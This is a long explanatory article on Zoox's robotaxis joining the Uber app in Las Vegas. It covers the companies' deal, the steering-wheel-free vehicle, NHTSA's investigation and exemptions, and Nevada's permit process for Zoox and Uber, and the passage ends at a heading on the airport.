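# Zoox robotaxis on the Uber app in Las Vegas

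## What Uber and Zoox agreed

A robotaxi is a car for hire with no human driver. Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, makes one with no steering wheel or pedals. Since November 16, 2026, people in Las Vegas have been able to ride in it by ordering a car on Uber, the ride-hailing app. The two companies announced the plan on March 11. Between then and the launch, Zoox obtained a federal exemption for the vehicle and, in August, began charging for rides, which had been free.

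### The terms

Zoox and Uber jointly announced a "strategic partnership" to offer Zoox robotaxis on the Uber app in Las Vegas in the summer of 2026 and in Los Angeles by the middle of 2027. Uber customers might be matched with a Zoox on "eligible trips". Uber does the matching by assigning a vehicle to each rider's request, and the announcement did not mention a button for ordering a Zoox. Zoox would continue to take bookings through its own app in both cities. The partnership was its first with an outside ride-hailing platform.

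The short announcement does not give the agreement's length, the number of vehicles, a map, or a definition of an eligible trip. Reuters' *Zoox and Uber tie up to deploy robotaxis on ride-hailing network* (2026) and Bloomberg's *Uber Strikes Deal With Amazon’s Zoox to Offer Robotaxi Rides* (2026) report that the deal runs for several years. The launch dates are tentative, since the companies wrote only that they "planned" to launch by then.

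Bloomberg reported that the companies did not disclose how they would share revenue or whether Uber customers would pay for the rides. In March, Zoox was still waiting for federal approval to charge for rides, the Las Vegas radio station X107.5 (2026) reported. Paid rides could therefore start on Uber in the summer only if that approval came in time.

The public terms also don't show whether either company promised the other exclusivity. Their actions since then suggest that both remained fairly free to work independently or with others. Zoox has its own app, and Uber has a second supplier in Las Vegas, the Hyundai subsidiary Motional. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, has called Las Vegas the first US city where riders can reach two fully driverless partners through Uber, according to Technopolis News' *Zoox robotaxis join the Uber app in Las Vegas* (2026). It is not public whether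 Zoox could sign a similar deal with one of Uber's competitors.

### The two companies

Tim Kentley-Klay and Jesse Levinson founded Zoox, which is based in Foster City, California, in 2014. Amazon bought it in 2020. Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026) gives the price as $1.2 billion, while Singh's *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber* (2026) gives it as about $1.3 billion. Levinson, who is still chief technology officer under chief executive Aicha Evans, told Axios that Amazon wanted more than driving technology and would not have bought the company without the vehicle. This is the seller's account of the buyer's motives, and Amazon did not respond when Axios asked about his remarks.

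Zoox has tried to do nearly everything itself. It designs and manufactures the vehicle, runs the depots and controls almost all of the customer's experience. Most of its competitors share this work with other companies. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, buys its cars from established manufacturers and lets partners run its depots. Levinson argues that a company in charge of every part can do things the others can't. Axios wrote that this approach could lead to a larger profit but gives Zoox more to get right.

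The Uber agreement is a departure for Zoox. A ride-hailing company normally reaches its customers through its own app, and Zoox has now let another firm fill that role for some of its trips. The reason may lie in two problems that Singh argues every robotaxi developer has to solve in turn: making the vehicle drive safely, then finding enough paying passengers to keep an extremely expensive machine busy. Zoox has spent more than a decade on the first. By August 2026 it had carried nearly a million riders in Las Vegas, San Francisco, Austin and Miami, but free of charge. Free rides on the Las Vegas Strip in a strange-looking vehicle are easy to give away, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people will pay.

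Zoox is also much smaller than Waymo. Its robotaxis had driven a little over 3 million miles on public roads by August, Axios reported, while Waymo's had driven more than 220 million and were making about 500,000 trips a week in 11 cities. Some of the gap comes from Zoox's approach, which the trade publication TTNews described as more cautious than Waymo's in putting a service on public streets.

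Uber started in 2010 and reports more than 72 billion trips since then. It matches riders with vehicles it mostly does not own, which for most of its history have been drivers' own cars. Driverless cars could make such a company unnecessary, and Uber spent some years trying to develop its own. It stopped in December 2020, when it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer. Amazon had bought Zoox a few months earlier.

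Khosrowshahi's present plan is close to the reverse of the old one. Other companies compete to build the best self-driving car, while Uber keeps the passenger, the booking and the payment. Oreskovic (2026), writing in *Fortune*'s technology newsletter, called this playing the field rather than getting too close to any single developer. Uber now has more than 30 autonomous-vehicle partners, but Technopolis News pointed out that this count includes delivery robots and drones, and that some of the partners have yet to begin commercial service.

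### The vehicle

The Zoox robotaxi is electric and boxy, and journalists often compare it to a toaster. It seats four passengers in two rows that face each other. It has no driver's seat, mirrors, steering wheel or pedals, because these are for human drivers. According to Oreskovic, in March 2026 it was the only driverless taxi carrying passengers on public streets that had neither a steering wheel nor pedals.

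The Zoox robotaxi drives equally well in either direction, so it can leave a dead end or a crowded hotel forecourt without turning round. Its wide, symmetrical doors open only on the side of the street that is safer for getting out. Cameras inside the cabin check whether the vehicle is clean enough for the next rider, and the system alerts passengers who leave a phone or a coffee behind.

Engineers call a vehicle like this purpose-built because its makers designed it from the start without driver controls. More commonly, companies add self-driving equipment to an ordinary car. Waymo does this with cars from Jaguar, Geely and Hyundai, and the Motional robotaxi on Uber in Las Vegas is a Hyundai Ioniq 5.

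The choice affects more than the seating. Ordinary cars already meet the federal equipment rules, several of which presuppose a driver, but Zoox needed an exemption from some of these rules before it could charge for rides. Ordinary cars also come from existing factories, while Zoox has to manufacture every vehicle itself and had made a little more than 100 by August 2026. If the software in an ordinary car fails, a person can get into the front seat and drive it away, but nobody can do that in a Zoox. For testing, Zoox avoids this last problem by also using ordinary cars retrofitted with its own driving system. Each has a safety driver, an employee who sits at the wheel and takes over if something goes wrong.

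### Driving without a driver

An automated driving system (ADS) is the software and sensors that do all the driving within set conditions. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detect what is around the vehicle. The software locates the vehicle on a stored map, estimates where nearby cars and pedestrians are about to go, plans a path, and sends commands to the steering, motors and brakes. It repeats this many times a second. Unlike the lane-keeping and cruise-control features in many private cars, which use some of the same sensors, an ADS does not require a person to watch the road as long as the vehicle stays within its set conditions.

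One of those conditions is the service area, the mapped streets on which the robotaxi may carry passengers. When Zoox's public service opened in 2025, riders could go to only five designated places, including Resorts World and the Luxor and New York-New York hotels, and the longest trip was about three miles, according to Value the Markets' *Amazon's Zoox launches its robotaxi service in Las Vegas*. A year later Zoox added its first airport, Harry Reid International, with rides to and from the Strip, according to Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026). By the Uber launch, the service area included parts of the city such as the Strip, downtown and the Arts District, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Uber запустил поездки на роботакси Amazon без руля и педалей* (2026). Zoox can't provide trips that begin or end outside the service area, which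 is presumably part of what the two companies meant by an "eligible" trip.

Sometimes a robotaxi gets stuck inside its service area, for instance where roadworks have changed a street or a parked truck blocks the lane. Zoox employs remote staff to help, and calls their work teleguidance. They look at what the vehicle's sensors show and send it advice, such as a suggested way around the obstacle. The ADS still does the steering and braking, and it must find the suggested path clear before the vehicle moves.

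### From free rides to the Uber app

Zoox opened its vehicles in Las Vegas by degrees, first to employees, then to their friends and families, and then to anyone with the Zoox app. Free rides for selected members of the public in San Francisco followed in late 2025. At the beginning of August 2026, days after the federal decision, the company set the date for its first fares in Las Vegas, as Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026) recorded. The main dates are these:

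| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 10, 2025 | Zoox opens free rides to the public in Las Vegas |
| March 11, 2026 | Uber and Zoox announce their agreement |
| Late July 2026 | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, grants Zoox an exemption for commercial service |
| August 10, 2026 | Zoox begins to charge fares in Las Vegas |
| September 3, 2026 | Zoox begins service at the Las Vegas airport |
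| November 16, 2026 | Uber begins to match riders in Las Vegas with Zoox robotaxis |

The Uber launch missed the promised summer by about eight weeks. Technopolis News, which has the most detailed account of the launch day, gives no reason for the delay. The wait for federal approval may explain part of it, but not all. Zoox had its exemption before the end of July and was collecting fares on August 10, with six weeks of summer left, but its vehicles didn't appear on Uber for another fourteen weeks.

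A shortage of vehicles may have contributed to the missed date. Khosrowshahi told investors on Uber's third-quarter earnings call that the driverless service in Las Vegas was starting with limited fleets, and that a separate option for ordering an autonomous car would come "as availability and reliability improve". However, he was talking about a future feature of the app, so the remark is weak evidence that a shortage caused the delay.

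By November the companies had added to the March plan a multiyear deal to be the rideshare and robotaxi partners of MGM Resorts International at its Las Vegas properties. They will work on pickup points, drop-off points and signs there. Zoox already had experience at two MGM hotels, the Luxor and New York-New York, which were among its five original destinations.

In March the companies gave mid-2027 as the date for Los Angeles. Reports of the November launch, in Technopolis News and Kommersant among others, say only 2027, which may be journalists' shorthand. Zoox itself planned to begin there before the end of 2026, starting with rides for employees and their families and friends, as it did in Las Vegas.

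## Getting federal approval for a car with no steering wheel

NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety agency, writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), and each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet them. No US regulator has to approve the safety of a new car before it goes on sale. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process*, the standards cover avoiding crashes, protecting people during a crash and helping them survive afterwards. Some standards set a level of performance, while others require particular equipment, such as rearview mirrors.

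A manufacturer certifies a vehicle by putting a label on it. It must first take "reasonable care" to make sure the vehicle complies, but it does not have to send NHTSA any test results, as Zoox (2022) pointed out in a letter to the agency. NHTSA can inspect the vehicle later, and a violation can lead to a recall.

The law forbids a company to sell a vehicle or put it into commerce if it doesn't meet a federal safety standard, unless NHTSA exempts it. A demonstration exemption allows a company to run specified vehicles for a purpose such as a public trial. To earn money from them, the company normally needs a commercial exemption, which lawyers often call a "Part 555" exemption after the regulation that governs the process. Zoox maintained for three years that it needed neither exemption, but eventually obtained both.

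### Zoox certifies its own vehicle

On June 30, 2022, Zoox certified that its robotaxi met every applicable standard. The company had told NHTSA of its plan that spring and invited officials to visit.

Zoox explained its reasoning in November, in reply to questions from NHTSA. It had classified the robotaxi as an ordinary passenger car, listed the standards for passenger cars, and worked out which of their requirements applied to its design. It could use NHTSA's published tests unchanged for 20 standards, and it made minor adjustments to the tests for four more. For another three, it devised its own way of applying the controls, presumably because the published tests were written for cars operated by a person.

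Some standards seemed to require equipment that only a human driver would use. For these, Zoox relied on the purpose of each rule and on NHTSA's history of reading old rules generously when technology changed. In 1997 the agency applied its standard on ignition keys to an electronic key card. In 2016 it accepted, under the same standard, that a car could apply its own brake without a driver's foot. Leaving out the mirrors on the grounds that nobody in the car needs to look behind is a bigger step, because in both earlier cases a new device did the old device's job.

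NHTSA had begun asking questions on September 6, 2022. In its order to Zoox, it quoted the company's claim that its certification team had "hundreds of years of collective experience" and asked for the basis of the certification. The answers did not satisfy the agency, which opened a formal investigation on March 3, 2023. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023), the notice that opened the case, said the investigation would look in particular at how far Zoox had relied on tests it had devised itself and how far it had decided that certain standards did not apply.

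Zoox could have asked for an exemption in 2022 but certified the vehicle instead. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency's closing summary of the case, called the company "an outlier in the industry" for doing so. But an exemption did not look promising at the time. Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors has since shut down, sought one for its Origin shuttle and never received it, as InsideEVs noted.

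### What the inspectors found

In 2024, three NHTSA employees examined two vehicles at a Zoox facility in Las Vegas, using calipers, a ruler, scales and masking tape. Their report, which NHTSA sent to Zoox in December, listed "apparent noncompliances" with eight standards. NHTSA did not publish the report, but the *Washington Post* obtained copies from state regulators. Its article appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Robotaxis without a brake pedal or mirrors* (2025).

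NHTSA had changed its standards in 2022 to allow vehicles without a steering wheel, so the missing wheel was not among the violations. The inspectors objected to the lack of a brake pedal, rearview mirrors, windshield wipers and defoggers. They also found that the windshields were made of the wrong type of glass.

The windshield glass is a different sort of problem from the rest because it affects what happens to passengers in a crash, whoever is driving. Zoox could reasonably argue that leaving out a mirror harms nobody, since a computer that uses cameras and lidar doesn't need one. Michael Brooks, executive director of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called the glass "a big screwup" and wondered what other faults might come to light only in crash tests.

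Specialists disagreed about how much the report mattered. Matthew Wansley, a professor at Cardozo School of Law, said the findings did not necessarily make the vehicle unsafe and had nothing to do with how well it drove. Phil Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thought they proved that Zoox would bend the rules to get ahead. He thought the company had bet that it could expand faster than regulators could react.

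If so, the bet had begun to look risky. California requires autonomous vehicles to comply with the federal standards, and Wansley said he did not see how the state could let Zoox keep testing without an exemption. Nevada had taken no action in response to the report.

### The demonstration exemption

Zoox relented on June 5, 2025, and applied for an exemption. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), the company still described its certification as "reasonable and logical", acknowledging only that NHTSA read the standards differently. It wrote that it was applying "in order to resolve this matter" and would keep its robotaxis on the road while it waited.

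NHTSA granted the request in 60 days. For years it had used this type of exemption for imported vehicles, including 347 with automated driving systems between 2016 and 2024. NHTSA said Zoox's was the first for automated vehicles built in the United States. The same day, August 4, 2025, the agency closed its investigation, which had grown from one vehicle to 64. Zoox had to cover or remove every statement that the vehicles met the federal standards. It had already taken some 2023 models, which were not included in the exemption, off public roads. The closing summary does not mention a fine.

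NHTSA (2025) set 28 conditions in the permission letter. The most important one for the business was a ban on fares. Zoox had argued in its request that the law did not expressly prohibit commercial activity under a demonstration exemption, but had offered to run the trial without fares anyway. The rides were therefore free when the public service opened in Las Vegas five weeks later.

Other conditions gave the agency a close view of the vehicles' behavior:

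- Zoox could run no more than 50 vehicles at a time until it had reported on a full month of operation and met with NHTSA to discuss it.
- It had one business day to report a crash or an injury, and five to report lesser events, such as a vehicle that sat in a traffic lane for more than two minutes and could not continue without help.
- Every month it had to list each unplanned request for remote help, each loss of connection lasting more than 15 seconds, and each instance of very hard braking or acceleration, along with the miles that every vehicle had driven.
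- A trained remote assistant had to be on duty whenever the vehicles were running, ready to make any of them stop or pull over.

Zoox also had to tell passengers about the exemption before they boarded. Children under eight could not ride, and older children needed an adult with them. The permission was due to expire on August 4, 2026.

### The application to charge fares

Zoox applied for the commercial exemption on August 22, 2025, less than three weeks after it received its earlier exemption. It asked for a two-year exemption covering up to 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA announced in September that it had received the application (*Zoox, Inc.--Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption*, 2025). It then asked the company more about the vehicle, its driving system and its operations. Zoox's answers are dated January 2026.

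On March 11, 2026, the day Uber and Zoox announced their partnership, NHTSA asked for public comments on Zoox's application for a temporary exemption. Its notice, *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026), had been available for inspection the day before, so the companies could have known the process was moving. NHTSA wrote that it had made no decision on the merits. It gave the public until April 10 to respond and received 120 comments.

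NHTSA approved the application on July 29 and announced the decision the next day. The exemption took effect on July 31, four days before the demonstration permission was due to expire. It was the second commercial exemption for an automated vehicle and the first for one that carries passengers, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

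Before NHTSA changed its rules, a commercial exemption could cover only vehicles built after the company received it, which would have excluded Zoox's whole existing fleet. The agency therefore issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before the usual public comment period ends. The rule allows NHTSA's administrator to extend an exemption to vehicles already built. Without it, Zoox would probably have had to build new robotaxis before it could collect its first fare on August 10.

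### The eight standards

The exemption covers parts of eight standards, which NHTSA (2026) listed in its notice of the grant. In plain words, the vehicle fails them for these reasons:

| Standard | What the relevant part calls for | Why the Zoox robotaxi fails |
|---|---|---|
| 103 | A system to clear frost and mist from the windshield | It has no defogger |
| 104 | Windshield wipers and washers | It has no wipers |
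| 108 | A turn-signal control that cancels when the steering wheel turns back | It has neither a steering wheel nor a hand control for the signals |
| 111 | Mirrors and other means for a driver to see behind | It has no mirrors |
| 135 | A brake that the driver works with a foot | It has no brake pedal |
| 201 | Sun visors for the front seats | It has no driver to shade and no conventional front seats |
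| 205 | Approved types of glass | Its windshields are of a different type |
| 208 | Airbag warning labels in set places, including the sun visor | It has no visor to carry the label |

The explanations for standards 108, 201 and 208 are partly inference. In 2022 NHTSA asked Zoox how a vehicle without a steering wheel could meet the turn-signal rule, but Zoox's answer is confidential. NHTSA's planned revisions to standards 201 and 208 concern sun visors and warning labels, and Zoox included an airbag label in its application.

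Standards 201 and 208 cover how a vehicle protects the people inside it during a crash. An exemption from part of a standard leaves the rest in force. The robotaxi has seat belts and airbags, including a horseshoe-shaped airbag that Zoox developed for its seats, which face each other.

### What "at least equal" means

The law offers four grounds for a commercial exemption. Zoox chose the one that required it to show that complying with the eight standards would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. NHTSA also had to find that the exemption was in the public interest and consistent with the aims of the federal vehicle-safety law. In its comment on the application, MEMA (2026), a trade association of vehicle suppliers, cited a different ground, that an exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a new safety feature.

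The brakes are the easiest example. Standard 135 requires a pedal, but it also includes stopping tests. In the basic test, a driver brakes from 100 kilometers per hour (62 mph), pressing the pedal with no more than a set force, and the car must stop within 70 meters (230 feet). A Zoox has no pedal, but an engineer can send the braking command electronically and measure the distance in the same way. If the vehicle stops within 70 meters, it meets the stopping distance required of a car with a pedal. Zoox claimed in 2022 that its independent brakes and active suspension gave it shorter stopping distances.

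This comparison misses a second use of the brake pedal, which lets someone in the driver's seat stop an ordinary car if its software fails. A Zoox passenger can only call for help on a touchscreen or use the emergency door release. Zoox relies on redundancy instead, and says it designed the vehicle to keep operating safely when certain systems become unavailable. To judge whether the two arrangements are equally safe, one would need to know how often the systems fail and what happens when they do.

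NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the vehicle's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle", according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026). Outsiders can't easily check this because Zoox asked the agency to keep parts of its application, appendices and answers confidential, and NHTSA put redacted versions in the public file.

### The question NHTSA could not ask

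The exemption mostly did not depend on how well the vehicle drives, even though a short stopping distance is of little use if the software fails to notice a pedestrian.

No federal standard yet sets a performance level for automated driving systems. NHTSA acknowledged this in its decision and added that, when considering an exemption, it "has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" (quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too*). The agency could compare a Zoox with a car that has mirrors and pedals, but could not require Zoox to drive better than a person as a condition of the exemption.

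The exemption is therefore weak evidence that a Zoox drives safely. Wansley had similarly pointed out that the inspection report found fault with the equipment but did not show that the vehicle drove badly. Zoox argues separately that its software is safe.

Safety campaigners think the agency should have had more evidence. Peter Kurdock, general counsel of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, complained of "no data behind the promises" in Zoox's plan, the Associated Press reported in *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light* (Funk and O'Neil, 2026). The group's president, Cathy Chase, told Axios there seemed to be "a finger on the scale" in favor of mass deployment. Kurdock's complaint is hard to assess. Zoox submitted nine appendices and answered follow-up questions, but because of redactions in the public versions, readers can't always tell whether evidence is missing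 or hidden.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organization funded by insurers, objects that most companies do not publish how many miles their autonomous vehicles drive, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate. It also says that it is unclear which incidents companies must report, and that they report many minor ones that a human driver would not. The demonstration letter required Zoox to give NHTSA monthly mileage for every vehicle, but it did not require the company to make those figures public.

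Morrison defended the exemption by telling Funk and O'Neil that people who wrote standards in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s could not have foreseen a car that drives itself. Such a car doesn't need wipers or side mirrors, Morrison argued, and will never drive drunk or distracted. Morrison conceded that robotaxis have done unsafe things, such as passing stopped school buses, but said that NHTSA responds quickly with investigations and recalls. Earlier in July, Morrison had written to the developers of autonomous vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers. Zoox recalled its whole fleet that month over a failure to detect heavy smoke, and NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026) is dated two weeks before the grant.

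Both sides can be right, because they are addressing different questions. Morrison makes a good argument for dropping the mirrors and wipers, but it is much less reassuring about the driving, because a computer that never drinks can still make mistakes that a sober person would not. To catch those mistakes, NHTSA relies mainly on monitoring the vehicles after they enter service.

### The terms

The exemption lasts until July 31, 2028, and covers up to 2,500 vehicles in each 12-month period, the most the law permits. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* gives that figure as annual, which makes 5,000 in all, though some news reports gave 2,500 as the total for the two years. Zoox had 105 vehicles at the time, and one year's allowance is about 24 times that, so for now Zoox is limited by how fast its factory can build vehicles.

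Zoox may not sell the vehicles to the public. It must keep all its remote operators in the United States, publish maps of where the robotaxis run, and report crashes and inappropriate stops. Morrison said NHTSA could withdraw the exemption if it saw major safety problems.

A separate document, called an Operational Authorization, sets detailed limits on where and how the vehicles may run. NHTSA can revise it without reopening the exemption. According to the law firm Baker Donelson, a company can start commercial service at once under an initial authorization and ask for changes later. The agency may have no power to demand better driving before it grants an exemption, but it can attach whatever terms it considers appropriate. It can therefore restrict a vehicle to easier conditions until it has seen more of how the software performs, then loosen the limits as it gains confidence. In March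 it promised to publish the letters in which it changes such terms.

Shopifreaks' *Amazon’s Zoox starts charging for robotaxi rides in Las Vegas* (2026) summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report on some of the first limits on the paid service. Zoox may not use roads with a speed limit above 45 mph, or drive in heavy rain, snow or thick leaves. Each vehicle must show riders where to send a complaint to NHTSA.

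These limits closely resemble the ones in NHTSA's letter for the free demonstration service. The agency restricted the robotaxis to roads of 45 mph or less in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. It prohibited driving in heavy rain, snow, fog or smoke, in winds above 25 mph, and on roads that were flooded, icy or hidden under sand, gravel or "large quantities of leaves". The close match makes the newspaper's report easy to believe, although some details may have been different for the paid service.

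In Las Vegas, the speed rule matters much more than the rule on leaves. A 45 mph limit keeps the robotaxis off the freeways, even though they can reach 75 mph. If the old wind rule still applies, it could also stop the service on some days, because strong gusts are common in the desert city. The 2025 letter allowed a vehicle to depart from the limits briefly when it had to react to a sudden emergency.

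### New rules, and Tesla's different approach

Zoox may eventually stop needing an exemption, because NHTSA is rewriting the standards that assume a human driver. The agency said in July that individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary" when it has finished. It has proposed changes to the rules on defrosting, wipers and brakes, including one in June that would allow robotaxis without brake pedals. It plans to propose others on lighting, mirrors, sun visors and warning labels.

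Together these would address seven of the eight standards that Zoox fails, all but standard 205, on glass. This fits what the inspectors found in 2024, when glass was the only problem in their report that had little to do with the absence of a driver. Unless NHTSA adds standard 205, Zoox may have to change its windshields or seek another exemption after July 2028.

The agency also wants to create the first federal performance standards for automated driving. It is paying for a three-year, $5 million research consortium with an affiliate of SAE International, the engineering society, to gather the necessary data. Morrison expects to develop the standards before the Trump administration ends in January 2029. That is optimistic, because a three-year project that began in the summer of 2026 would still have several months left then.

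Tesla has started producing its Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi that also lacks a steering wheel and pedals, without applying for an exemption. Axios reported that Tesla expects the Trump administration to remove the rules blocking the car, so that Tesla can certify it itself. Rob Grant, a former executive at Cruise, Aurora and Lyft who now helps run the research firm AUTNMY AI, thinks the Zoox decision helps Tesla. NHTSA has now stated that the quality of the driving software is not central to meeting the standards, and critics have long questioned Tesla's software, which relies on cameras alone.

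InsideEVs wrote that Tesla would need an approval similar to Zoox's. This seems right while the old standards remain, because NHTSA's statement concerned driving ability and does not excuse a missing brake pedal. If the agency finishes the new brake rule and the others in time, Tesla may be able to certify the Cybercab without difficulty. Otherwise, Tesla will be in roughly the same position as Zoox in June 2022.

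Zoox's experience might not deter Tesla. The inspection report came two and a half years after Zoox's certification, and the exemption took another eight months. But Zoox could put its vehicles on public roads during that time, and the investigation ended in a permit. It did have to wait until August 2026 to charge a fare, a delay that would do more harm to a company ready to build in large numbers.

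## Getting permission to pick up passengers in Las Vegas

The federal exemption allowed Zoox to charge for rides in a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox also needed state approval to pick up passengers, because states register vehicles and license taxi services. When NHTSA announced the exemption, Zoox was still working with regulators in Nevada and California to meet their requirements for paid rides, Smart Cities Dive reported.

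Two Nevada agencies regulate robotaxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) oversees the vehicle and its driving system, and the Nevada Transportation Authority (NTA) licenses the company that sells the rides. A robotaxi also needs permission from whoever controls the place where it stops, which in Las Vegas is often an airport or a casino.

### Putting the vehicle on the road

The DMV's powers come from chapter 482A of Nevada's statutes, *Autonomous Vehicles* (Nevada Legislature, 2026). The chapter normally requires a person to be in a seat from which they can take control immediately. It exempts a "fully autonomous" vehicle that can reach a "minimal risk condition" if its driving system fails. A minimal risk condition is a reasonably safe state, and stopping can count. The Zoox robotaxi has no driver's seat, so it can use Nevada's roads only under this exemption.

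Before a company tests an autonomous vehicle on public roads in Nevada, it must show the DMV proof of $5 million in insurance or put up the same amount in cash or a bond. During testing, it must report within ten business days any crash that injures someone or causes more than an estimated $750 in damage. To be registered in Nevada, the vehicle must have the label that manufacturers attach under federal certification rules, so the state relies partly on the federal system.

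Only the DMV may regulate the technology, and any rule on it from another agency or a local government is void. But the DMV's power is limited, because its regulations may not add to the requirements in the chapter. It may require a certificate that a vehicle complies, but the manufacturer can write that certificate. It can impose an administrative fine of up to $2,500 for a violation.

### Licensing the company

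Chapter 706B, the Nevada Legislature's *Autonomous Vehicle Network Companies* (2026), applies to any company that connects passengers to fully autonomous vehicles for compensation, whether or not it owns the vehicles. The definition fits Zoox when it takes a booking through its own app, and seems to fit Uber when it sends a rider a Zoox robotaxi.

Such a company needs a permit from the NTA. It must carry insurance, inspect each vehicle before putting it into service and at least once a year afterwards, and send the NTA an annual report by May 15. It must give riders the license plate number before they get in. If it can't provide a wheelchair-accessible vehicle, it has to direct the passenger to another service that can, if there is one.

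The application fee rises with the number of vehicles the company wants to run in its first 12 months, reaching $500,000 for a fleet of more than 7,000, according to the Nevada Administrative Code (2018). The NTA keeps the fee if it rejects the application. In later years, the company pays an annual assessment based on its revenue in Nevada. The permit records the fleet limit the company requested and paid for, so a limit of 1,000 robotaxis is weak evidence of how many the company will run, or that anyone has judged that number to be safe.

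The crash reports that chapter 706B requires contain little detail. A company must report twice, on its first six months and its first 12 months of operation, giving the number of crashes and the highest, lowest and average amounts paid for injuries and for property damage. The reports cover only the time between accepting a request and letting the last passenger out, so they omit crashes that happen while an empty robotaxi waits for its next booking. They are confidential, and the public can see only combined figures, which the NTA must send to the Legislature or one of its offices by December 1 each year. The reports are mainly meant to show whether the required insurance is sufficient, so they are of little use for comparing companies' safety.

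### Zoox's own permit

Zoox holds permit AVNC 001. The Nevada Transportation Authority's *Order and Permit* (2025), dated June 18, 2025, allowed Zoox to run up to 65 vehicles in Clark County. The temporary permit covered only free rides, and Zoox could not transfer it to another company without the authority's approval.

When Zoox won its first federal exemption that August, the NTA told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that it would issue a permit for paid rides once Zoox had submitted several compliance items. Zoox could not have used the permit then, because the federal exemption prohibited fares. In July 2026 the NTA allowed paid rides and raised the limit to 100 vehicles, according to *Tesla asked Las Vegas for 5,000 robotaxi permits* (Gioino, 2026). That is far below the federal limit of 2,500 vehicles a year, but Gioino put the number running on the Strip at roughly 50, so Zoox could still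 double its fleet there.

### Uber's permit for 1,000 robotaxis

On July 10, 2026, Uber applied through a subsidiary, Aviari Services, for its own permit to run up to 1,000 robotaxis in Clark County during the first 12 months. InsideEVs reported that Uber planned to get the vehicles from Zoox and Motional. The Nevada Transportation Authority's (NTA) commissioners unanimously approved the application on August 20, along with applications from Waymo for 1,000 vehicles and Tesla for 5,000 (NTA, 2026).

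The approval did not give Uber a permit immediately. The Nevada Transportation Authority's *Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026) includes a draft of the order, under which Aviari first had to:

- provide an affidavit and an inspection report for each vehicle;
- show that it had the required insurance;
- submit its fares;
- notify the NTA when its app was ready, so that staff could check it against the rules;
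- report any material change in its operational or financial fitness;
- pay any outstanding fees.

Once staff had checked all this, the NTA would issue a permit numbered AVNC 004. The draft gave Aviari 120 days to comply, until around December 18, after which the NTA could cancel the approval. According to the public announcement, however, Aviari has 120 days after the permit is issued to begin service. The commissioners also required a 24-hour emergency contact for first responders. Aviari needs the NTA's consent before it changes its service area or operating limits.

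These dates may help explain why Uber and Zoox missed their summer launch. Uber applied four months after it announced the partnership, and the approval came with only a month of summer left for the remaining steps.

It is less clear how the two permits relate. Chapter 706B lets a robotaxi company collaborate with other licensed carriers, including ordinary ride-hailing companies, so Uber could perhaps have offered Zoox's vehicles under Zoox's permit alone. The August records also do not show whether a Zoox vehicle ordered on Uber counts toward Zoox's limit of 100, Aviari's limit of 1,000, or both, which will matter if Zoox wants to run more than 100 vehicles in Las Vegas. Rides booked on Zoox's own app need only Zoox's permit.

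### The taxi companies object

On August 13, the companies behind the Yellow, Checker and Star cabs filed a protest against Uber's application and asked to take part in the case. They said they managed more than 1,000 taxis and "nearly half" of the taxis on Las Vegas roads. These figures are hard to reconcile, since Clark County has about 3,530 authorized taxis and 1,000 is less than a third of that.

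The taxi companies' main complaint was unequal treatment. Nevada limits the number of taxis in Clark County and fixes their fares, partly to prevent an oversupply that could destabilize the business. Robotaxis faced no such limit, and Tesla, Waymo and Uber were together asking for 7,000 of them, about twice the number of taxis. The taxi companies also cited safety problems at Waymo and Tesla, but did not mention Zoox's recall over heavy smoke the month before.

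Vaughn Hartung, the NTA's chairman, rejected both filings the next day. He pointed out that chapter 706B forbids the NTA from applying the taxi laws to robotaxi companies, so the unequal treatment was the Legislature's choice. His reading seems right, since the law is explicit on this point. It doesn't settle whether the law is unfair, as the taxi companies argue, but only the Legislature can change it.

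Hartung wrote that the DMV, not the NTA, regulates automated driving technology, and that another operator's safety record was not a reason to refuse Aviari a permit. In Waymo's case in July, he had ruled that even an applicant's own safety record was not a criterion for a first permit. The NTA must issue the permit within 30 days if the application is complete and the company meets the listed requirements, but it can suspend or revoke the permit later.

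It seems neither state agency had to conclude that Zoox's robotaxis drive well before the company could charge passengers in Las Vegas. The NTA leaves the technology to the DMV, and the DMV can't add to the short list of requirements in its chapter of state law. NHTSA has more say because it can set conditions on how the vehicles drive when it grants an exemption. It used this power to keep Zoox off faster roads and out of bad weather.

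The NTA can also limit where and how the vehicles run. In July it gave Tesla an interim permit for ten robotaxis, which had to stay on an approved corridor along the Strip and drive no faster than 45 mph. A day after the article appeared, the commissioners approved 5,000 vehicles for Tesla. This made it harder to believe Gioino's suggestion in the article that the NTA was using Zoox's gradual growth as a template.

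The taxi companies had better grounds for complaining that they could not read Uber's application. They had asked for a copy but had not received even a redacted one. The NTA had promised to respond by August 14, the day after protests were due. Hartung replied that their right to public records was a separate matter and did not entitle them to delay the permit.

### The airport

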